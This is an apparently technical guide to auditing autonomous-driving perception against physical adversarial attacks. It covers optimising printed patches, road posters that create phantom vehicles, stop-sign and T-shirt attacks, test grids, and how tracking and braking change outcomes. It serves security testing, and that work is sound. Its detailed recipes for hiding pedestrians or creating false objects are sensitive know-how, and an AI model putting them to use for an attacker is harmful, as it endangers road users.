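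The tolerance follows from the planned stopping margin. In the example, overestimating the distance by up to 2 metres uses up the margin without a collision, while a larger overestimate leads to an impact. Underestimates can be larger, because at 50 km/h a car 30 metres ahead triggers emergency braking only if the model places it more than 9 metres too close. A testable criterion could read: "At 50 km/h, under each attack in the test plan, the predicted distance of a pedestrian or vehicle 15 to 30 metres ahead shall exceed the measured distance by more than 2 metres in no more than 1% of frames." The developer would have to justify the 1% and supply the real response time, braking rate and margin.

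The model should first meet this criterion without an attack. In He and colleagues' night scenes, one network overestimated the distance to vehicles by an average of 13.9% on clean images, or about 2.8 metres for a vehicle 20 metres away. Part of that error may come from averaging over a rectangular box that includes some background. If the rest is real, the network would exceed the tolerance even with an unscratched cover.

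## Patches and other attacks placed in the scene

Attackers make printed patches that shift a depth estimate in almost the same way as ones that hide a pedestrian. The losses differ, but both kinds of patch must work despite distortions from printing, lighting and the camera, and keep working as the vehicle approaches.

### How to optimise a patch

Suppose the attacker wants a detector to miss a pedestrian. Write x for a street image, p for the patch, and t for one random combination of size, angle, position and brightness. The software pastes the patch into the image:

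A(x, p, t) = (1 − Mₜ) · x + Mₜ · t(p)

The mask Mₜ is 1 at the pixels that the transformed patch covers and 0 everywhere else, so the attack can't change anything outside the patch. The attacker then looks for

min over p of [average over x and t of L(f(A(x, p, t)))] + λ₁ · TV(p) + λ₂ · NPS(p)

Here L is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, such as the highest "pedestrian" confidence among the boxes around the person, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the other two terms. As with any patch, there is no ε.

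The average, called expectation over transformation, is taken here over street images and transformations of the patch. It can hide a weakness, because a patch that works in 90% of frontal views and no side views has the same average as one that works in 45% of both.

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch. A row of eight pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 7, while a row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has 1. From further away, the camera averages neighbouring pixels, so the alternating row turns into uniform grey while the two blocks remain visible. The smoothness term therefore favours patterns that still work at a distance.

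The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. One common form adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour. If a pixel in the patch is pure green (0, 1, 0) and the nearest printable colour is (0, 0.65, 0.31), that pixel adds 0.47 to the score.

*AdvScene* compares these ingredients by embedding finished patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and rendering them from many viewpoints. The patches are meant to make a classifier report a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Patches optimised without random transformations hardly worked from other viewpoints. Geometric transformations brought most of the improvement, while blur, noise and compression on their own had almost no effect. More smoothing helped a little. The printability term made no systematic difference, which suggests that restricting the colours weakens the attack little.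 However, the comparison used renderings, not prints, so it can't show whether the term helps with a real printer.

### From stickers on signs to patterns on people

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. Their attack could change one region of an image by any amount, without trying to keep the change unnoticeable. A printed sticker next to a banana could make a classifier identify the image as a toaster. Eykholt and colleagues applied the idea to road signs in 2018 with an attack called RP2. Jiang and colleagues describe its patches as imitations of graffiti that made a classifier mistake one sign for another.

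Attacks on detectors came next. ShapeShifter (2018) used expectation over transformation to create stop signs that fooled the detector Faster R-CNN. DPatch, from the same year, disrupted detectors with a small patch that didn't have to touch any object, but only in digital images. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that kept a detector from finding the person holding it. Most patch pipelines still resemble theirs, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025).

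The early sign patterns no longer work well. *PADetBench* tested 48 detectors in simulation, and the RP2 pattern lowered recall for signs by at most 7.4 percentage points on any detector, and the ShapeShifter pattern by at most 4.5. An auditor who reuses a published pattern is running a transfer attack, often from a model that is many years old. A fair test needs a new pattern optimised on the detector under audit.

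### Where the pattern goes

A patch on the object has the most direct effect, but an attacker who can't put one there may still succeed with a patch beside it, because a detector's score for a box also depends on the surrounding pixels. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* mentions a printed background patch, used against aerial detectors, that trades off effect against area. *PADetBench* and *AdvScene* both put the pattern on the target, so an auditor worried about an attack on an uninvolved pedestrian can't rely on their results.

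A texture covers the whole object, so it stays visible from all sides. *PADetBench* compared front-only and full coverage in a small test with patterns on people. One detector, CornerNet, found 87% of people both without a pattern and with random noise. A pattern called AdvTexture reduced this to 81% when it covered only the front and to 74% when it covered the whole surface. Two other patterns were also more effective with full coverage.

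Posters on the road are instead meant to make the detector report an object that doesn't exist. The attacker needs access only to the road surface.

Some patterns also need a trigger. The patch by Jiang and colleagues stays harmless until someone projects coloured light onto it or puts an object such as a traffic cone nearby. In one example, green light makes the detector miss a stop sign, and a cone makes it report "no passing". An inspector who photographs a suspicious sign in ordinary light might therefore find nothing wrong.

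### AdvRoad: posters that create false vehicles

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes AdvRoad, an attack on 3D detectors that use only cameras. It uses 2 × 4 metre posters that resemble asphalt so that drivers don't notice them.

Wang and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into poster images, with two losses. One comes from a second network that learns to tell the posters from more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road surface. The other comes from the detector and falls when the detector reports a vehicle at the poster's position. They then kept the generator fixed and searched for the random numbers that worked best in a particular scene.

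Posters were placed digitally in 1,000 street scenes, at two positions per scene, each 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. An attack counted as a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table shows success rates for three detectors with the same backbone.

| Detector | No poster | Random poster | Picture of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
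| BEVDet | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

On BEVDet4D, a control using a plain picture of a vehicle worked almost as well as the optimised poster, so that detector's main problem is that it detects flat pictures as vehicles. On BEVFormer, nearly all of the attack's effect came from the optimisation.

The 62.6% also depends on the second stage, which adapts the poster to the scene. Without it, the generator's posters succeeded in only 23.4% of attempts on BEVDet. Wang and colleagues also counted every detection with a confidence above 0.1, so a vehicle with a higher threshold would discard some of these false objects.

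An earlier poster, with pixels optimised directly and no attempt at disguise, had a 91% success rate against BEVDet. After the researchers retrained the detectors on images of that poster, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time after similar retraining, probably because its generator produces many different posters.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed one poster on cheap banner fabric and trained a detector for their own camera. The poster succeeded in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. Wrinkles and partial covering lowered the success rate less than shade did, to 40.2% and 43.8% respectively. The attack therefore survives printing, but the physical results include no plain or random poster for comparison. Since a random poster fooled BEVDet 8% of the time and a vehicle picture 30%,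 some of the physical successes may have little to do with the optimisation.

A car approaching a poster at 50 km/h takes 0.22 seconds to go from 10 metres away to 7 metres away, which is fewer than four frames at 17 frames a second. Only a system-level test can show whether the car would brake for an object that appears so briefly.

### AdvAD: one patch for several detectors

AdvAD is designed for attackers who don't have the target model's weights. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and placed it at the centre of each object. Their loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss and adds a smoothness term, but has no printability term. They also blanked out random squares of the patch during training so that the whole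 effect wouldn't depend on one spot.

The table gives mAP on COCO photographs. SSD is the only one of the three detectors not used to make the AdvAD patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| White | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, an earlier attack | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

AdvAD clearly transfers to SSD, and the comparison with plain patches shows that it does more than cover the objects. But its lead over AdvPatch, which used a single detector, is only 5.4 points on COCO and 2.5 on PASCAL VOC. On VOC, AdvPatch was slightly stronger against YOLOv5, so the claim that AdvAD beats all earlier attacks isn't quite right.

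The adaptive weighting of the two detectors contributed little, since removing it raised mAP by at most 0.4 points. This may be because the published rule lowers each detector's weight in proportion to that detector's loss, and here a high loss means that the patch hasn't fooled the detector yet. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 47% and 53% after normalisation, so the attack now gives less weight to the detector it hasn't fooled yet. An auditor who wants one patch that defeats every detector should instead shift weight toward the detectors with higher losses.

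Removing the smoothness term or the classification loss weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN but made it slightly stronger on SSD, so these terms may help more on the detectors used for optimisation than on unknown ones.

Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed it indoors and outdoors on people and vehicles. They report high success rates in these tests but give only example pictures, which show that the printed patch can work but not how often.

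### PADetBench: 48 detectors under identical conditions

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues) imported the patterns of 23 published attacks into the CARLA simulator. It rendered each main attack on vehicles or people in 7,200 images, one for each combination of 3 objects, 10 kinds of weather, 2 camera heights, 8 directions, 5 distances and 3 places. It also rendered the same scenes without a pattern and with random noise on the object, keeping camera position, light and weather identical. With 48 detectors and separate tests of individual factors, this came to 8,256 evaluations.

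ACTIVE, a texture for whole vehicles, was the strongest attack. Most attacks on people had success rates below 20%, and some detectors found people more often with a pattern than without. AdvTexture did best among these, but the median detector lost only 7% of its recall to it. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle textures were designed for views from all sides, whereas most patterns for people are flat and designed for a frontal view.

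The table shows how six detectors coped with ACTIVE. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Recall: normal / noise / ACTIVE | mAP: normal / noise / ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | 74.6 / 32.8 / 23.2 | 63.6 / 11.4 / 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6 / 47.9 / 26.8 | 77.2 / 37.5 / 14.1 |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7 / 80.2 / 48.6 | 87.4 / 47.2 / 20.5 |
| EfficientNet | 97.7 / 97.4 / 91.2 | 88.1 / 71.1 / 50.6 |
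| DDQ | 98.3 / 97.6 / 97.2 | 80.9 / 55.0 / 45.7 |
| YOLOv6 | 98.5 / 98.2 / 96.8 | 90.7 / 82.4 / 74.7 |

Random noise accounts for 81% of DETR's loss of recall and 63% of Faster R-CNN's. These detectors have trouble with any strangely painted car, so an auditor who compared only the normal car with the attacked one would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the optimisation.

Lian and colleagues rely mainly on recall, so they count DDQ among the most robust detectors, but its mAP nearly halved. The two measures probably disagree because recall also counts boxes with low confidence, which a vehicle might ignore. The YOLO detectors did comparatively well on both measures. However, these were mostly transfer tests with patterns made for older models, so they don't show how well YOLOv6 would withstand a texture optimised on its own weights.

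### Working out one test grid

Under the example requirement given earlier, an A3 pattern on a pedestrian's chest may make the detector miss the pedestrian in at most 5% of the frames in which it otherwise finds them, at 10 to 40 metres, in daylight and at dusk. An A3 sheet covers about 15% of a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels records the sheet as 59 × 84 pixels at 10 metres and 15 × 21 at 40 metres. If the pedestrian turns by 60 degrees, its width in the image halves. The transformations used to optimise the pattern should cover this whole range.

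The centre of the chest may not be the attacker's best position for the sheet. If the requirement allows any position on the chest, the auditor should optimise the position too, then fix it before the test.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* measures distance in a straight line from the camera to the person, and the viewing angle between the direction the person faces and the camera's axis. With these definitions, and dummies instead of people, a grid could look like this:

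| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres | 7 |
| Viewing angle | −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 degrees | 5 |
| Light | Overcast, low sun, dusk | 3 |
| Dummy | Four sizes, each with different clothes | 4 |
| Sheet | None, plain, random pattern, attack pattern | 4 |

That makes 7 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 1,680 combinations, with 60 for each distance and sheet. Sixty is close to the minimum needed to support a miss rate below 5%. If the detector finds the dummy in all 60 images with the attack pattern, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that it misses the dummy in fewer than 5% of such images, provided that the images are independent. With 45 images, the same result would only support a limit of 6.4%. Images in which the detector misses the dummy even without a sheet don't count, so the auditor should plan to take some extras.

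If each combination takes a minute to set up, the grid takes 28 hours. A third of the combinations need dusk, and with half an hour of usable dusk each evening, those would take 19 evenings. Driving towards the dummy and using the frame nearest to each planned distance reduces the work to 240 passes. Of these, 80 are at dusk, which takes three evenings at one pass per minute. At 30 km/h and 17 frames a second, the car moves half a metre between frames, so the nearest frame is at most 25 centimetres off. The remaining frames are useful for studying tracking, but they are too similar to count as independent evidence.

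*AdvScene* instead varies nine factors one at a time, with 91 values each and three noisy versions of each value, for 2,457 views per scene. This produces detailed curves but gives little information about combinations, such as a view that is both distant and oblique. In its driving scenes, patches on roadside signs also had a lopsided effect, because a car passes a sign on one side only. For signs, the auditor should therefore take the angles from the vehicle's actual path.

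### Controls, and the way from simulation to the track

The plain sheet shows the effect of covering part of the pedestrian. The random pattern shows the effect of an unusual design, so its colours and blotch sizes should match those of the attack pattern. Suppose the detector misses 2 of 60 dummies with the plain sheet, 6 with the random pattern and 24 with the attack pattern. The verdict depends on all 24 misses, whatever their cause. From the comparison, the developer can see that optimisation accounts for about 18 of them, and that the detector also has some trouble with ordinary printed clothes.

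The work can proceed in order of cost:

1. Optimise several patterns with full access to the detector, and test them digitally on images not used for the optimisation.
2. Run the whole grid in a simulator, including the controls, and keep the two or three strongest patterns.
3. Print them, photograph the prints with the vehicle's own camera, and compare the colours with the intended ones. If they differ noticeably, optimise again with the colours the camera recorded.
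4. Test the prints on a stationary dummy at the shortest, middle and longest distances.
5. Run the grid on the track with the detector's final weights and thresholds.

If a pattern works in the simulator but not on the track, the auditor should find the step where the effect disappears before treating the track result as a pass.

### Why results fail to repeat

The first obstacle is that printing can change an attack's colours. Wang and colleagues noticed this in their poster, and they credit its success to the random changes in brightness, contrast and noise during training. Another laboratory with a different printer and fabric might get a different success rate, so an audit report should name the printer, material and finish, and the auditor should keep the prints.

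The camera changes the pattern again when it adjusts exposure, colour and sharpness. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* cites research in which differences between cameras strongly affected how stable a patch attack was. A test with a phone camera therefore can't replace a test with the vehicle's camera at its normal settings.

The choice of distances and angles can change the result even more. For *AdvScene*, researchers printed patches, attached them to seven objects (including three road signs), and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The table shows how often the patches fooled an image classifier.

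| Distance | Up to 15° | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The overall rate was 45.3%, but someone could report 63% or 20% from the same experiment by choosing which photographs to count. The 66.9% figure also breaks the expected pattern, which is a reason to publish the number of images used for each cell.

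Simulated results can likewise be wrong for some views and not others. When the researchers pasted the patch onto the image as a flat picture, they predicted a success rate of 59.9% for close views from over 45 degrees, where the real patch almost never worked. Their 3D reconstruction predicted that case correctly and came within one percentage point of the real overall rate. For frontal views beyond 3 metres, however, it predicted 42.2% when the real rate was 24.7%. The overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is accurate for driving, where nearly all relevant distances are longer than 3 metres.

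Published attacks can also look strong because their designers tested them in easy conditions. When Lian and colleagues left out rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, they reproduced the published result for ACTIVE on YOLOv7 almost exactly, with the score falling from 93 to 41. Over the full set of conditions, mAP fell only from 90.6 to 76.2. If an auditor tests only on a clear day at short range, the result may overstate the risk in the rest of the operational design domain. An average over all weather may hide a serious weakness on clear days if it is the only figure reported.

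Some errors come from the test software. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) lists four faults found while preparing a test with printed decals on model vehicles. Each produced a believable wrong value and no error message. One program assumed a field of view when it failed to read the real one from the image file, and another took the decal's size from a settings file instead of from the decal. If software assumes a focal length of 2,000 pixels for a camera that has 1,600, it will calculate that a sheet 20 metres away is at 25 metres. The auditor can catch both mistakes by measuring the print and a few distances with a tape.

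## From a model error to what the vehicle does

A patch that hides a pedestrian in half of all camera frames may cause a collision on every drive or on none, depending on which frames those are and what the rest of the software does with them. To find out, a tester needs a closed-loop test, in which the model's output moves a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next camera image. In an open-loop test, the model processes recorded video, which stays the same whatever the model outputs.

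### How tracking, planning and control change an error

A tracker typically creates a track once an object appears in H frames in a row, and deletes it after R missed frames in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware, an open-source driving system. If an attack hides a pedestrian in every second frame, an existing track survives because the tracker never misses the pedestrian five times in a row. But if the same attack starts when the pedestrian comes into view, the tracker never gets three detections in a row and never creates a track. An attack that fails for ten frames and then succeeds for ten also hides the pedestrian in half the frames, but it causes the tracker to delete an existing track.

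Tracking can also amplify an error. With another setting from the same paper, H = 4 and R = 40, four false detections in a row (a fifth of a second at 20 frames a second) would create a phantom object that lasts at least two more seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds.

An attack can make the car stop too late only if it still works at the distance where the planner has to start braking. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 metres to stop. An attack that hides a stop sign at 40 metres but fails at 20 therefore leaves enough room to stop, while one that works until 10 metres does not.

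Control software can override a misled model. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three driving agents from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. They optimised patches to stop or steer the car, with access to the neural network's weights but not to the rest of the agent. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, compare the network's planned path with the next GPS target and steer towards the target if the path points too far away from it. Stopping attacks often worked on several agents, but steering attacks had to be tailored to each agent's controller and rules. A plausible reason is that a GPS route gives the direction of travel but doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear. An attacker who knew the GPS rule could also aim for a steering error just below its threshold.

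### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with three attacks: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. They filmed each sign from the roadside position where a car would pass it, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found it in each distance range. In a simulator, they then randomly deleted correct detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and ordinary speed and steering controllers.

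The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances, but none caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The car always had a track of the sign before it reached its braking point. Under the SIB attack, for example, the YOLOv3 detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

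The 71% figure for RP2 on YOLOv2 was misleading. Beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 never detected the sign, even without an attack. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign in 66% of frames, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Testing an unaltered sign as a control would have revealed this without a driving simulation.

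After ten runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The reported zeros are least certain for the older detectors at higher speeds. Wang and colleagues report no violations without an attack at any of the three speeds in their first table. But in a later comparison they included only speeds at which the car never ran an unaltered sign, and they left out 30 and 35 mph for YOLOv2 and 35 mph for YOLOv3.

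Deleting detections at random probably also made the test easier for the car. If a detector has a 70% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others, it has a 17% chance of missing all five frames in a given run. On a real road, neighbouring frames share the same light and viewing angle, so misses tend to come in longer runs, which cause the tracker to delete a track.

### Designing the attack around the vehicle

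The same researchers then changed two things about how the attacks were optimised. Earlier attacks sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range. But a sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a sign twice as wide in the image should get a quarter of the weight.

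Wang and colleagues also changed the range of distances, optimising the patch only for those between the minimum braking distance and the detector's maximum range. They call this the system-critical range, because hiding the sign makes no difference once the vehicle is too close to stop in time, or while it is still too far away to detect the sign at all.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden in the critical range, before → after | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
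|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 72%. Neither change was enough alone. The size weighting raised the rate by about 20 points on average, and the narrower range raised it by about 28. The 10% figure also required an extra smoothness term. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to start braking farther from the sign, where it is small in the image and the attack works best.

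Even the unmodified FTE attack caused violations when the car braked more gently. The main test's braking distances imply a deceleration of about 6 m/s², and at that rate the attack caused no violations at 35 mph with any tracker setting. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at the same speed, it caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. At this lower deceleration, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and at 36 metres the attack hid the sign in every frame.

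Pedestrians were in more danger than the stop-sign results suggest. An existing adversarial T-shirt pattern led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs. With YOLOv5, the rate rose from 0% at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph. Redesigning the pattern raised the average to 82%. The detection rates behind these results came from patterns inserted digitally into real videos. The comparison includes no runs with an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions may have come from detector errors unrelated to the pattern. The simulated car also had no lidar or radar to check the camera's result.

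### Sign recognition in cars on sale

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by largely the same team, appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025 and tested four cars of model year 2023 or 2024 from popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving five functions to test. The team computed each of the attacks RP2, SIB and FTE on two public detectors and tried the six resulting signs on every function. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

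Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two succeeded in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. However, with only three runs each, a combination with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, while the test covered one model each from four.

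The test also measured only what the car displayed to the driver. An attack counted as failed if the dashboard showed the right sign, and the test did not require any car to brake in response.

Looking for an explanation, the team found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. They held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Those three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed its location. Ordinary object tracking keeps a missing object for at most about three seconds.

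### How memory changes the odds

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign has to succeed at all ten, so with a 90% success rate at each chance, it hides the sign in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of passes. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once, so even with a 10% success rate at each chance, it produces a false sign in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of passes.

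The paper turns this into two metrics. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a detection. The car then has m = d/(vt) chances. If the tester measures success rates f₁ to fₙ in n equal stretches of road, the system-level success rates are:

Hiding: SysHA = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

Creating: SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all stretches are multiplied together. A single stretch with a success rate of zero therefore reduces the hiding score to zero, however well the attack works elsewhere. The team used these metrics to rescore published attacks on stop signs:

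| Hiding attack | Access | Average over frames | With sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| SIB | Transfer to six other models | 38.9% | 12.4% |

Another version of SIB creates false signs. With white-box access, it succeeded in about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its score with memory was 87.6%. That score was 64.2% on the six other models. An auditor who compared the two versions by their averages over frames would therefore have focused on the wrong one.

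The scores in the table are averages over three speeds and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, but the result depends heavily on the storage time. At 30 mph, the formula gives the white-box SIB attack a 70% chance of hiding the sign if the car needs one second to store it, but less than 0.1% if a single frame is enough. An auditor who uses these metrics therefore has to measure the storage time, t, on the actual vehicle.

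Speed matters for the same reason. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, an attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign in about 10% of passes at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The slow drives on the car park roof were therefore a hard test for hiding attacks, and some of the 28 failures might have been successes on a road.

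The chances of success at different distances are not really independent. If lighting determines whether the attack works for a whole pass, the hiding attack with 90% success hides the sign in 90% of passes instead of 35%. If it always works at nine distances and never at the tenth, its average is also 90%, but it never hides the sign for a whole pass. An attack that creates signs with an average success of 10% could produce a false sign in 10% of passes or in all of them. An auditor should therefore count the complete approaches in which an attack succeeds, and use the formulas only to decide which attacks to try.

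Neither metric covers an attack that makes the model read one sign as another. For a speed limit sign, if the car replaces its stored reading with later ones, the result depends on the last stretch of road before the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the result depends on the furthest stretch from which it can store one.

### Driver assistance with OpenPilot

OpenPilot is open-source software that controls speed and steering while a driver supervises. When Chen and colleagues attacked it with Auto-PGD, its estimate of the distance to the car ahead was off by an average of 34 metres when that car was within 20 metres, and by about 8 metres when it was further away. Random noise caused an error of only 0.3 metres at close range. These are open-loop results from recorded video, so they don't show whether a car would have crashed.

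In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator. They added errors directly to the model's output, matching the size of errors that earlier patches had caused, rather than using actual patches. They therefore assumed that the attack had worked and examined how the rest of the car responded.

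The effect of a model error depends heavily on which sensor the emergency brake uses. In one scenario, the car travels at 50 mph (80 km/h) behind another at 30 mph. The simulated emergency brake starts at a time to collision of v/3.8 seconds, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. Here that is 5.9 seconds, or a gap of 53 metres. If the brake had its own radar, it would start at that gap. If it relied on the camera model, an error of 34 metres would make a car 20 metres ahead appear to be 54 metres away, just too far to trigger braking. Some cars have separate sensors for emergency braking, some don't, and some switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active.

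Safety functions can also interfere with each other. OpenPilot's firmware blocks commands to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², which limits the harm from a phantom obstacle. But at that rate, a car needs 71 metres to stop from 50 mph, so the same limit is dangerous if the system detects a real obstacle late. In the simulation, emergency braking took priority over this check. The study assumed that drivers need 2.5 seconds to react, during which a car travels 56 metres at that speed.

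The study concludes that basic safety functions and human drivers may prevent more accidents than some machine-learning defences. Attacks on steering remained hard to counter, although very alert drivers did much better.

### End-to-end driving models

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with lidar. They altered only the camera images, adding blur of the kind that sound can cause in an image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or digital ghost objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

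| Agent and disturbance | None | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 100 | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Transfuser, ghost objects (ε = 4) | 100 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Transfuser, strong interference | 100 | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Interfuser, ghost objects (ε = 4) | 74.2 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Interfuser, strong interference | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

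Continuous blur lowered both agents' scores even though both used lidar. The other rows are harder to interpret because disturbing fewer frames sometimes did more damage, and Interfuser did better under some attacks than without any. All the results come from one route of 1,130 metres, with one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Since one collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score to 60, many of these differences may be due to chance.

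The score also doesn't distinguish between failures with very different consequences for other road users. Transfuser scored close to zero both with blur in every frame and with strong interference in every frame. With blur, it had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. With interference, it committed no infraction because it stopped after about three metres.

Interfuser held up better against most of the disturbances. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to a safety controller that limits its actions. The controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route.

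*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computes a single perturbation per video that disturbs steering and speed together. With white-box access and a budget of at most 5 grey levels, it changed the steering output by an average of 3.5° to 29°, depending on the model, and the speed by 11 to 22 km/h. The tests used 14 short recordings and scored each perturbation on the same video it was optimised for, so they don't show that the attack would work on a new road. They were also open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would have left its lane. The three models it attacked are simpler than the agents that Sahu and colleagues tested.

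### Vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained six of these models to recognise signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles. They compared the models with conventional networks on images containing adversarial shadows, road patches and vehicle camouflage. The conventional networks lost 33% to 74% of their performance. According to the abstract, the vision-language models lost under 8% on average, but in the paper's table their accuracy fell by about 8.5 percentage points on average and by 15.8 at most.

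The difference is still large, but the attacks were designed for conventional networks, so this only tests how well they transfer. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimises vehicle camouflage directly against Dolphins, a vision-language model for driving. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also scored single images, with no vehicle in motion. One of their models took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres in that time. A newer model took 80 milliseconds.

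*ReasonBreak* (2026) provides early closed-loop results for driving models that reason in words before they act. Successful attacks added about three to four collisions, depending on which input the attacker changed. One of the models, Alpamayo1.5, often left the road even without an attack. On such an unstable model, an attack can replace one accident with another, so the collision count may hardly change even though the attack altered the driving.

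### Do model-level tests exaggerate the danger?

For attacks that hide stop signs, success rates averaged over frames often overstate the effect on the vehicle. The average counts missed detections at distances where the car doesn't need the sign, and it ignores the car's ability to track and remember a sign it has already detected. The 28 failed attacks on commercial cars fit this explanation, but those attackers also lacked access to the cars' models, and the test can't show which of the two caused the failures.

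The published attacks failed in simulation partly because their designers had not considered where a car brakes. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, using the same detectors and the same kind of patch, the car ran most of the signs. A system-level test with an old, unadapted patch is therefore as weak as an FGSM test on a hardened classifier, and passing it does little to show that the complete vehicle is safe.

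A model-level test understates the danger of some hazards. If the car stores the signs it detects, an attack that makes it see a false sign needs to succeed only once. A car can't store pedestrians by location as it does signs, because they move, and the T-shirt pattern caused collisions in almost half the runs even without modification. When time for system-level tests is short, auditors should test false signs and hidden pedestrians before hidden stop signs.

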